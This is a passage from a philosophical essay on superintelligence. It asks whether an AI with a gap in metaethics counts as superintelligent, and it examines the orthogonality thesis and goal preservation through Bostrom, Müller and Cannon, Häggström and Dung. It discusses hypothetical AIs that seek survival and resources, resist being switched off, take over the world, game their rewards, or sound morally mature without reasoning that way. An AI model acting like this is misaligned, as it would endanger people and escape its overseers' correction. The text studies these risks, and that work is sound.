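Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to $-1$ gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $p$ approaches $-\infty$.

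Fourati thinks the arithmetic mean is too lenient because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, so a system without working memory can't fully use its other strengths. GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, gets 58% of an ideal AGI's score on the arithmetic mean of ten abilities, but 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. The two lower results are mainly due to its score of zero for storing long-term memories.

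Even the 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the whole product zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise the 16% to about 40%. Fourati finds the harmonic mean too punitive on its own and prefers to average the results for all values of $p$ from $-1$ to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to 24% than to 58%, but agreement with one hard test is weak evidence for a way of weighing every ability.

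Three of the four measures put the uneven AI above the human level of 1. Its metaethics score would have to drop to about 0.00005 to bring its geometric mean down to 1, and to about 0.14 to bring its harmonic mean down to 1. Its arithmetic mean could not fall below 2.7, however low that score was. The AI's exact overall score is therefore arbitrary, but the conclusion that it is above humans overall holds up well unless one judges it by its worst domain alone.

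Bostrom's definition depends on how many domains the system greatly exceeds humans in, not on its average performance. The uneven AI greatly exceeds humans in nine out of ten domains, so it is a superintelligence if "virtually all" means at least 90%, but not if it means at least 95%.

If we divide the same abilities into 100 domains, with metaethics still one of them, the AI greatly exceeds humans in 99% of them and passes the stricter threshold too, even though its abilities have not changed. We could get the opposite result by keeping the other nine domains whole and splitting metaethics into four domains, covering its questions about meaning, truth, knowledge and motivation. The AI would then exceed humans in nine of thirteen domains, or 69%, and fail both thresholds.

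A better approach is to ask which gaps ought to count. Most people would not hold an inability to catch a ball against an AI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence, as Stephen Hawking's case shows. The post criticizes this argument and calls the accompanying charge of anthropocentrism unfair, but separability is still a useful test. We can learn a lot about a system's general intelligence from a missing ability that is closely connected to many others, but little from one whose absence affects nothing else.

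### Could a system be bad at metaethics alone?

Metaethics borrows most of its tools, so most of its puzzles have a close relative in some other subject.

The question of what moral sentences mean belongs partly to the philosophy of language. An expressivist who thinks "wrong" expresses opposition has to explain the sentence "if deleting the minds is wrong, ordering the deletion is wrong too", since a person can say this without opposing anything. "Probably" raises a similar problem if saying that it will probably rain expresses confidence instead of describing the weather. Whether moral properties exist over and above natural ones is a question in metaphysics, where philosophers also ask whether minds exist over and above brains. Epistemologists ask how anyone can know about numbers, which, like moral facts, no instrument detects. Whether a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel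 no pull against it is partly a question for psychology, which also studies smokers who think they ought to quit.

A system that was superb at all the related non-moral puzzles but hopeless at the moral versions would have a local gap. This is possible, but it would need a special cause. One candidate is training that teaches a system to recite safe answers whenever a moral word appears. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which tests how well language models judge critiques of philosophical arguments, raises the worry that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. Its ranking of models doesn't support this, since newer and larger models generally did better, but it doesn't measure how well the same models would have done without the training. Another candidate is a missing input, like the colour-blind scientist's. A system without emotions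 might lack the data that the moral puzzles are about and still do well on the puzzles about numbers and rain.

A system might instead know all four subjects but be unable to combine them. Such a system would do badly in the philosophy of mathematics as well as in metaethics, because in both fields an answer to one question often makes another harder. In metaethics, for example, someone who says that wrongness is unlike anything in nature must then explain how anybody finds out about it.

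If an AI is bad at metaethics, the likelier reason seems to be that it lacks a faculty other domains also need. This might be the ability to judge whether a premise is plausible when neither experiment nor proof can decide. Lawyers need it to interpret a vague statute, and physicists need it to choose between interpretations of quantum mechanics that predict the same results. If ten of the 100 domains depended on this ability and the AI scored 0.2 in all ten, its arithmetic mean would be back at 2.72 and it would only just meet the 90% threshold, which it would fail if an eleventh domain were affected.

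Current systems give some reason to take shared gaps seriously. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports that the best language models match people on many cognitive functions and occasionally beat them, but lag in self-awareness and in metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Someone who can't tell which of their beliefs lack support will have trouble in any subject that consists largely of checking assumptions. The benchmark didn't test metaethics, so the link between these weaknesses and metaethics is a guess.

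There is also evidence against assuming we know which gaps AI will have. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates that several AI systems have roughly the same cognitive profile, with language and social cognition among their strongest abilities and instrumental reasoning among their weakest. Philosophers usually imagine an AI with nearly the reverse profile, brilliant at finding means to its ends and obtuse about everything else.

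The operator could look for a gap with matched pairs of problems. For example, the operator might ask the AI how anybody could know that the deletion is wrong if wrongness has no effects on anything, and then how anybody could know that there are infinitely many primes if numbers have no effects on anything. If the AI fails only the moral problem, its gap is probably confined to metaethics. If it fails both, the gap probably extends to the philosophy of mathematics too.

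A third AI might solve both problems brilliantly when the operator sets them but never raise either unprompted. It can solve the problems, but it may lack the ability to notice that they arise. An AI that is reassigning hardware may say nothing about the minds because it doesn't care, or because it didn't notice that the reassignment had a moral side. Rewarding it for listing every assumption behind its plan would help show which. If the list includes the assumption that the minds don't matter, the AI was able to see it all along.

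It can be hard to tell whether a low score reflects a gap in reasoning or a bad test. *MoReBench* (2025), which scores language models' answers to moral scenarios, found that they averaged 85.1% on avoiding harmful outcomes but only 64.9% on the logical process of moral reasoning, which may reflect a weakness in reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) replies that even some smaller models perform well under conditions that better elicit the ability.

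An evaluator could also make the opposite error and overlook a gap. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the reasons that models gave in moral dilemmas with the actions they chose, and rated both by stages of moral development. Some models gave advanced justifications for choices rated at a lower stage. The paper's hypothesis is that training taught these models how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that normally produces it. If that is right, an AI could sound like a distinguished metaethicist and still have a gap in its theoretical reasoning.

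### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Two engineers have studied the operator's AI. One says it is superintelligent and the other says it is too bad at metaethics to count as superintelligent, but they may not really disagree.

David Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* with a story from William James. A man runs round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means.

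His test is to ban the expression and have the parties look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, where the disagreement is more than verbal and is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and otherwise it was probably verbal.

When the parties to a dispute define "superintelligent" differently, they can replace the word with two numbered terms. Let "superintelligent-1" mean greatly exceeding humans in every domain, and "superintelligent-2" mean doing so in at least 95 domains out of 100. If the engineers accept the same scores, with 99 domains at 3 and metaethics at 0.2, they will agree that the AI is superintelligent-2 and not superintelligent-1. If they also agree on everything else, their dispute was only about the meaning of "superintelligent".

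Even then, the word "superintelligent" might matter. Chalmers points out that verbal questions have serious consequences in law and wherever a word carries strong associations. If a treaty banned superintelligence, a company might argue that the ban didn't cover its system because the system was bad at metaethics. That would be a reason to write treaties in terms of what a system can do.

Most real pairs of engineers would still disagree if they stopped using the word "superintelligent", perhaps about the AI's other abilities. One might think the gap is local, while the other expects the AI to misread statutes and make mistakes in the foundations of statistics too. The matched problems could help settle this factual disagreement. If both engineers accept the 95% threshold, the answer may also settle whether they should call the AI superintelligent, because that depends on how many domains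 the gap affects.

They might also disagree about whether the gap will last. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) shows how to state the argument for an intelligence explosion without mentioning intelligence. It starts with an ability, such as programming, that a system can use to build successors with more of that ability. It then asks whether some other ability people care about, such as doing philosophy, increases too. Philosophical ability does if, for any level of it, there is a level of programming ability above which every system of the relevant kind has at least that much philosophical ability. An endless series of ever better programmers whose score in metaethics stayed at 0.2 would be a counterexample.

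Chalmers doesn't assume that every ability improves as intelligence increases, and he suggests that wisdom might do so less than calculation. But he also notes that a system can create other systems with abilities it lacks, so one that is poor at metaethics might still build one that is good at it. It would need some way to recognise that it had succeeded, though, and human experts would struggle to agree on one.

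A savant system can be dangerous whether or not it counts as superintelligent. The intelligence explosion itself needs no skill at philosophy, as in Good's version of the argument. Chalmers adds that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent. Schneider has similar worries about savant systems that act through the internet, since an AI pursuing almost any goal may come to seek resources and its own survival. *Satori Before Singularity*, an essay about what might lie beyond human-level AI, lists an out-of-control system with superhuman power and little cognitive sophistication among the existential risks.

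The engineers can still disagree about whether the gap would make the AI easier to stop. If the gap is local to metaethics, it's hard to see how it would. A chess computer is no easier to beat because it can't do metaethics. A gap shared with other kinds of reasoning could make the AI easier to stop, because an AI that is bad at weighing inconclusive considerations might misjudge what its opponents intend. By Chalmers's standard, a disagreement about danger isn't really part of the dispute over the label, since the doubter could accept that the AI is deadly and still refuse to call it superintelligent. But people who hear that a system isn't superintelligent may worry less about it than they should.

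Finally, they might disagree about how far to trust the AI. It has been right about chips, logistics and medicine, and now the operator wants its opinion on the deletion. If the gap is limited to metaethics, the operator can rely on the AI's account of the facts and get a second opinion on what "wrong" means. But if the gap also affects its reasoning in other areas, more of its advice becomes suspect, including advice that doesn't look philosophical.

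An AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to its reliability in metaethics. Suppose it gives good answers 98% of the time in 99 domains and 20% of the time in metaethics. Its overall rate is about 97%, and anyone who relies on that figure will trust its answers in metaethics, where it is usually wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same difficulty with present systems, whose failures are often local and hard to see. A system may answer one question correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly, with equal confidence. Metaethics has no agreed answers to check against, so a gap there could go unnoticed for a long time.

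Suppose, finally, that the engineers agree on every prediction about the AI but disagree about whether the operator should defer to it. Chalmers's test may not help further, because if they ban "should" and its synonyms, they might have no words left to express their disagreement. He makes an exception for such cases, since running out of vocabulary doesn't show that a moral dispute is merely verbal. The engineers may really disagree about who is entitled to decide what happens to a billion minds, and that disagreement would remain even if the AI had no gap.

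## Whether a general intelligence would question its own goals

Suppose the operator's AI has no such gap and reasons about wrongness better than any philosopher, but its only goal is to free up as much hardware as it can. Would it ever ask whether freeing up hardware is worth doing? If it decided that the goal wasn't worth pursuing, would it spare the billion digital minds?

### The orthogonality thesis

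If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, we can't assume that a general intelligence would question its own goals. The thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where almost every point represents a possible agent. One such agent is brilliant at planning, but its only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

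The orthogonality thesis allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. None of these exceptions rules out a goal for being pointless or cruel.

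Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, uses a thought experiment to make the thesis more plausible. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to as well. The strong form of the thesis adds that this agent needs no mental defect to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless. If it did need one, people who made paperclips for the money could be smarter than any agent that made them for their own sake.

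The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, and Bostrom says it doesn't follow that they would be easy to build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But an unrealistic agent may still be possible, so the objection works better against predictions drawn from the thesis than against the thesis itself. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the thesis to argue that a system can be extremely intelligent without being wise, since the thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. But anyone who thinks intelligence does imply wisdom will reject the thesis instead.

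### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for one kind of intelligence. They object to the way people combine it with another premise to show that AI threatens human survival:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
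3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

In their view, the first premise is plausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence, like the human kind but more of it. The second is plausible if the word means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a goal someone else has supplied. If both premises are true only because the word changes meaning between them, the conclusion doesn't follow. It would be the same mistake to argue that no feathers are dark because feathers are light and nothing light is dark.

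Müller and Cannon argue that if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, orthogonality would hold only for the instrumental part, not necessarily for the whole. The rest of a general intelligence might include an ability to question goals, and that ability could affect which goals it ends up with.

So Müller and Cannon look for a single meaning of "intelligence" that makes both premises true, and they first try general intelligence. A person whose parents had raised her to maximise paperclips could think about this goal, decide that it was silly and give it up. They ask why a general superintelligence couldn't do the same. They list four things that a defender of orthogonality might say: that the AI couldn't reflect on its goals, that it could but wouldn't, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the new ones. They reply that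 humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Humans sometimes revise their goals, which shows that general intelligence allows an agent to do so, but not that every general intelligence will. Some humans also learn the violin, and that doesn't give us reason to expect every general intelligence to learn it.

### Leaving the Go board

Müller and Cannon then try instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, already plays far better than people and threatens no one, because it evaluates only moves on the board. A Go program could be dangerous only if it also reasoned about things like its electricity supply and the people who can switch it off.

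Some writers call the set of things that a system treats as relevant to its problem a "frame", and they think a dangerous system would have to be able to widen its frame. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, expects an AI sent to fetch coffee to protect itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A Go program could likewise realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. To realise this, it would have to widen its frame beyond the positions on the board, and it is unclear why it would then stop before asking whether winning at Go is worth pursuing.

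To make the point vivid, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the program. They list thoughts that it could supposedly have, according to people who worry about such systems, and thoughts that it supposedly couldn't. The lists include these:

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly not accessible |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing the human, so I'll rob a bank. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
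| I can't win if I am turned off. | I am responsible for my actions. |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| I should kill all humans, to improve my chances of winning. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |
| | Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. |
| | Some goals are better than others. |

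It would be bizarre for a system to be capable of every thought about how to achieve its goal and none about whether the goal is worth pursuing. To bribe its opponent, the hypothetical Go-playing system AlphaGo+++ would have to predict how she will react, so it should understand why people think bribery is dishonourable. Müller and Cannon themselves raise the concern that a superintelligent planner would need to understand agents, including their ethical reflections on goals.

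There is a principle behind the line between the two lists, although they call it arbitrary. Every thought on the left helps the program work out what would make it more likely to win, while the thoughts on the right help with that only when they are about what other people believe. So the program may be able to think that some things are more important than Go, but have no use for that thought.

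Another of their examples has a similar problem. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who finds good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle. But the general gives up the battle to win the war, so she has revised a means to her goal without questioning the goal. She is closer to the program that protects its power supply than to one that wonders whether Go matters. Their example of an adult who lets a child win at chess is better, although an adult who does this probably never cared much about winning.

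### From questioning a goal to metaethics

Müller and Cannon write about ethics rather than metaethics, and an AI could do a lot of ethics without metaethics. AlphaGo+++ might decide that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones because inconsistent goals interfere with each other. It might also reach the normative conclusion that preventing suffering is more important than winning at Go. It could reach both conclusions without a theory of what makes such conclusions true.

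The claim that some goals are better than others leads to metaethics more directly. Suppose the operator's AI compares its present goal of freeing up hardware with the goal of protecting the digital minds. Its present goal scores higher if the standard is how much hardware is freed up, and the other scores higher if the standard is how many minds survive. Almost any goal ranks highest by its own standard, so these comparisons can't show which goal is better. One goal could be better without qualification only if there were a standard that doesn't simply restate one of the competing goals.

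The AI then has to ask whether such a standard exists and what it could consist of. A naturalist might point to facts about welfare, and a constructivist to what agents would agree to. An error theorist would say that no standard has the authority the comparison requires. An expressivist can say that protecting the minds is better, but the AI might wonder why it should adopt the attitude this expresses.

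A superintelligent AI could also evaluate its goals without engaging with metaethics. People often judge some goals to be better than others without a theory of what makes them better, and the AI could do the same using a standard its developers trained into it. It would have a reason to engage with metaethics if two of its standards conflicted, or if its operator asked why the standard was the right one.

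One could extend Müller and Cannon's argument to the standards by which an AI judges its goals. If it is arbitrary for an AI to question its means but not its goals, it seems equally arbitrary to question its goals but not those standards. But by the same reasoning, the AI should also question the standards by which it judges those standards, and so on forever. Every reasoner has to stop somewhere, so the fact that an AI stops at its goals is not enough to show that its reasoning is flawed. A critic would have to explain why goals are a worse place to stop than the standards used to judge them.

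### "Any goal is as good as any other"

Müller and Cannon consider one way to extend orthogonality to general intelligence, which is to suppose that an AI can't reflect on its goals because there is nothing to reflect on. On this view, any evaluation depends on a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), and comparing two utility functions would require a further goal. A function that maximises pain would therefore be as good as one that minimises it. They call this relativism and say that people who rely on it should state it openly and defend it.

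The repair is itself a metaethical position. It includes a claim about truth, that no goal is better than another except relative to some utility function, and a claim about knowledge, that nobody could discover otherwise. Physics and decision theory don't establish either claim. Someone who says that an AI can ignore metaethics because all goals are equally good has already taken a side in metaethics, and an AI that reasoned its way to this conclusion would have engaged in metaethics to reach it.

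The slogan "any goal is as good as any other" is also hard to state properly, because it sounds as if the goals were compared and all tied. A relativist who thinks there is no standard outside the goals should say that there is no such comparison to make. In either case, relativism would make reflection on final goals fruitless but not impossible, since an AI could still look for a better goal and find none.

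The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on moral relativism. Arbital presents it as a claim about which minds can exist, not as a claim that all moralities are equally valid. A paperclip maximiser only needs to work out which actions lead to more paperclips, which is a factual question. Its success wouldn't be evidence about whether paperclips are worth making, just as the existence of people who can't add isn't evidence about whether arithmetic is relative. A moral realist can therefore believe both that the maximiser is possible and that what it does is objectively terrible.

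Müller and Cannon also imagine that relativists would have to say extinction from AI is a "risk" only in their own ethics and that nobody can discuss whether a different ethics is better. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this a straw man. Although he is highly sceptical of moral realism, he says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day. He also cites the expressivist Simon Blackburn, who is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong.

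### Häggström's reply

Häggström thinks both premises of the argument for existential risk need only instrumental intelligence. He quickly dismisses two of the four claims that Müller and Cannon say a defender of orthogonality might make. He says a superintelligence that couldn't reflect on its goals wouldn't fit Bostrom's definition, because it would be worse than humans at something that matters. This is a little too quick, since the definition requires it to outperform humans only in "virtually all" domains. He also says an AI couldn't adopt a new goal and then fail to act on it, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

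According to Häggström, whether an AI would reflect on its goals or revise them depends on the kind of goal.

An AI would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to something else. A paperclip maximiser has to decide whether to build a mine or a factory first, and whether to spend a year improving its own software before doing either. The Go program that protects its power supply is also choosing an instrumental goal. On Häggström's account, it can act outside the game, rob a bank and take over the world without questioning whether it should try to win.

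He is less sure that an AI would reflect on its final goals. People reflect on the purpose of their lives more than other animals do, and by "extrapolating wildly" from this, one might expect a superintelligence to do so even more. But he thinks whether it would may depend on how its designers build it.

He expects an AI to revise its final goals rarely, if ever. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two options by how many paperclips each would produce. In most situations, keeping its current goal would produce more, so it keeps that goal.

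In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser could have reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps the maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, its captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal without having learned anything about the value of ecosystems.

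The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't see that, by some more fundamental measure, ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that changed its goal for that reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then to pursue that instead.

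This answer protects the claim that final goals are stable by redescribing every counterexample. We could say the same of the woman whose parents raised her to make paperclips. She would then never have revised a final goal either, and Müller and Cannon's evidence from human behaviour would be much weaker. But the answer makes the claim less informative. If an AI may turn out to have had the goal "make paperclips until you find something worthier" all along, we can't infer from its pursuit of paperclips so far that it would ignore a good argument against them. Häggström later concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

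Häggström also disputes the lists of accessible and inaccessible thoughts. A thought could be weakly accessible, meaning the AI can consider whether it is true, or strongly accessible, meaning the AI can also conclude that it is true. He agrees that every thought on the lists is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since humans can have them. But greater intelligence can make a false thought less accessible in the strong sense, just as a smarter agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

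He applies this to a thought from the second list, that killing all humans has negative utility if everything else is equal. For an agent that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the number of wins stays the same, the utility of killing everyone is zero, so the thought is false and the AI rejects it.

This reply isn't convincing, because it changes the subject. When a person says that killing everyone would be bad, she doesn't mean that it would reduce the number of Go games that some program wins, and an AI that took her to mean this would have misunderstood her. Häggström gives a better reply when he considers meanings that don't depend on the AI's goal. If "negative utility" means a net loss of pleasure over suffering, the AI can understand the claim, agree that it's true and carry on, because it doesn't care about pleasure or suffering. Unlike the first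 reply, this one doesn't require any view about what moral words mean.

Müller and Cannon responded to similar criticism in an online discussion of their paper. Häggström thinks the paper clearly assumes moral realism, but they said there that they had tried not to assume realism or anything else readers might reject. They only needed people to agree that thoughts like those on the second list are worth considering. On their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis implies that an AI can't consider such thoughts. A critic answered that the thesis concerns only what goals an agent can have, not what it can consider.

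The critic seems right about Bostrom's wording, which mentions only intelligence and final goals. If so, much of the dispute is verbal in Chalmers's sense. Without the phrase "orthogonality thesis", both sides can agree that a superintelligent Go program could consider whether Go matters. They still disagree about whether this would change what the program does. On that question, Müller and Cannon said only that the results of reflection would not be random. They admitted that they had no theory of normative judgment, which they would presumably need to predict those results.

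### Would moral knowledge change what it does?

Häggström accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" turned out to be true. It combines three claims:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will be compelled to act on it.

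The last claim is much stronger than the usual form of motivational internalism, since most internalists accept that a stronger motivation can outweigh the motivation to do what is right.

Derek Parfit's example of future-Tuesday indifference, which Bostrom quotes in his discussion of orthogonality, can make the Tall Order seem attractive. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will happen on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. But when he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He isn't confused about the calendar, and he knows that he will be the one who suffers.

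Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. If he is right, a preference can be irrational even when the person who has it holds no false factual beliefs and is very good at getting what he wants. An opponent of orthogonality might then argue that a sufficiently rational AI would recognize that the goal of making paperclips is irrational, just as a sensible person recognizes that future-Tuesday indifference is.

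But the example can also support orthogonality. The man could be a brilliant planner who books all his operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom's argument requires only that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent, whether or not he is irrational. More factual knowledge wouldn't help him either, since he already has all the relevant facts. An opponent could answer that he doesn't know that the day of the week makes no difference to how much a pain matters, and that a superintelligence would discover this truth as it discovers truths in mathematics. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician can often show that a false claim leads to a contradiction, whereas indifference to pain next Tuesday involves no obvious contradiction.

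Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, the AI could learn that the deletion was wrong and remain unmoved unless it already wanted to avoid doing wrong. Hume's view would help defenders of orthogonality, but Bostrom says that the thesis doesn't assume it. Besides the overriding desires and missing faculties discussed earlier, he suggests that someone might build an AI in which nothing works like a human belief or desire.

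The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence could be immoral even if sincere moral judgments always motivate those who make them. Dung grants this strong form of internalism for the sake of argument. Many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

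Dung replies by considering amoralists, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good advice but has no inclination to follow any of it. A strong internalist can accept that such people exist and say that the professor isn't really judging anything to be wrong, because on her view a moral judgment has to motivate the person who makes it. Perhaps he only uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. Similarly, if an AI says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies that the AI wasn't making a sincere moral judgment, which Dung says "is not comforting."

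If Dung is right, strong internalism makes it harder to show that a superintelligence would know the moral truth. Knowing that the deletion is wrong would require a genuine moral judgment, which would require the right kind of motivation, and intelligence might not supply that. Denying that the AI is superintelligent because it isn't better than humans in every domain would only change what we call it. Arbital notes that such an AI might still predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about morality.

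An AI that made no sincere moral judgments might be very good at metaethics. Error theorists don't believe that any act is wrong, but they still do competent work on what "wrong" means.

Few experts seem to accept everything the argument needs. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 41% toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. It also includes people whose internalism is too weak for the argument. The view the argument needs could still be true, but it would be reckless to rely on it when deciding whether to build such a system.

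Even an AI that always acted on the moral truth might not be safe for us. Häggström cites an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to maximise pleasure, were objectively true, the AI would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including our brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Why an AI might keep a bad goal

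Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept that an AI could change its goals. Dung thinks that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals but might have no motive to change them, because changing a goal usually looks bad when judged by that goal. He compares this to wanting his football team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side and make his team less likely to win, so his present goal gives him a reason to keep it.

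This is the same mechanism Häggström describes, and it applies to good goals as well as bad ones. Arbital uses the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would expect more people to die if he took it.

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might want to change its final goals. Others may refuse to trade with an AI they can't trust, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify this. It might also drop part of a goal that uses a lot of memory but almost never makes a difference. These changes don't come from moral insight. But an AI could also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, which would give it a reason to change them that doesn't depend on trade or memory.

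In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author deny that rational agents must preserve their goals in order to achieve them. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have. Suppose Dung does everything he can to help his team win on Saturday, stops caring about the team on Sunday, and plays for the other side on Monday. He never neglects a goal while he has it, so he never violates that requirement.

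One might object that there is such a time, the moment on Sunday when he decides to give up the goal. Even if the timing argument works, it shows only that an AI may abandon its goal without being irrational, not that it has a reason to do so. An AI built to choose whatever action scores highest by its present goal will normally reject a change of goal, whether or not rationality permits one. The argument matters more for systems that don't choose this way because, if it works, we can't predict that they will keep their goals just by assuming they are rational.

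The argument also makes the Gandhi example less helpful. One of its proponents notes, in a comment on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, that an agent who believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to become someone who will do it. Gandhi might refuse the pill for this reason. A paperclip maximiser that thinks nothing is wrong has no such reason, so we can't simply infer what it would do from what Gandhi would do.

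Another worry is that humans do seem to change their final goals. Dung suggests that our final goals might be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This makes humans look more like the paperclip maximiser, but it seems to leave out most of what people live for. His stronger reply is that an AI's goals may come from a process that has little to do with its reasoning, even if human goals don't.

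In reinforcement learning, for example, developers choose a reward function and train a system to score highly on it. They can do this with almost any function, including silly ones. Systems that play video games have collected rewards by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. If the reward function determines the system's goal, such a system can become very skilled without its goal becoming any more sensible. Dung cautions that nobody knows whether developers could train the wide range of abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward function, and that if they trained a system in another way, its final goal would be harder to identify.

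Armstrong has an argument that doesn't depend on how developers train the system. It starts with an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only gives accurate answers to questions about the world. Somebody connects it to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The second AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took various actions, then picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Müller and Cannon could ask why the human-level AI wouldn't question its goal, since it also has general intelligence. But the second AI doesn't need general intelligence. If the oracle can predict how many paperclips each action would produce, a very simple program can pick the action with the highest number.

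The oracle might know more about metaethics than any human, but the combined system would not use that knowledge, because the simple program only queries the oracle about paperclips. Someone who thinks that superintelligence guarantees moral behaviour has to say either that no one could build such an oracle or that connecting it to the program would fail, and neither seems likely. The system would still make paperclips whether or not the pair counts as a single intelligent agent.

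### The engagement we can expect

Even if all of these objections are right, a superintelligence would still be able to question its goals. Häggström thinks that it could consider any moral thought that humans can, and Dung allows that it might be the best at writing ethics papers. Neither says much about metaethics in particular, but an AI that can follow a human argument about whether some goals are better than others can presumably also understand the question of what would make such a claim true. An AI that has to predict and persuade people would need much of this understanding anyway.

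Whether the AI would inquire into metaethics depends on its goals and situation. Bostrom sees no general reason to expect an agent to seek knowledge that is useless to it. The AI that frees up hardware might study metaethics briefly if it had to win over an ethics committee, then drop the subject. It might also study metaethics out of curiosity, if its designers had made it curious. Müller and Cannon ask why the AI would stop short of questioning its goals. That is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that it would question them, but it doesn't show that it would.

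Uptake is the hardest to defend. General intelligence doesn't guarantee it, and the argument from realism and internalism works only if several contested claims are all true in unusually strong forms. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which seems right. He also mentions an intermediate possibility that Armstrong suggested to him. As an AI reflects, its goals might settle into one of a limited number of stable patterns, with its initial goals partly determining which one.

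The AI is much more likely to act on its conclusions if its goal already allows for them, as in Häggström's example of an AI that makes paperclips only until it finds something worthier. That goal would give the AI a reason to work out what "worthier" means.

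## Whether carrying out complex or moral goals requires metaethics

Few developers would give an AI a goal that mentions what is "worthier", but even an ordinary goal can leave a lot open. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks that this gives ethics a way in, even if the goal is only to make paperclips. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Programmers can't write out a final goal of any real complexity in advance.
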